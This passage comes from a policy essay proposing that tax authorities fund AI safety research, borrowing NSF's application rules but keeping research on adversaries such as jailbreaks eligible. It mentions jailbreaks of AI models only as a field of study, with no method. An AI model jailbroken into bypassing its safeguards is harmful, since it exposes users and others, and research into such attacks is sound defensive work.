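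NSF's application rules would also be worth copying. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, identify the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test whether they had achieved it. A tax authority could require the same before a project begins and pay the credit if the laboratory carries out the test, whatever the result. This would give officials evidence of a project's effect without making the researchers' income depend on success. But the tax authority should not copy NSF's exclusion of research on adversaries, because that would rule out work on jailbreaks, where Ren and colleagues found that greater capability did not bring greater safety.
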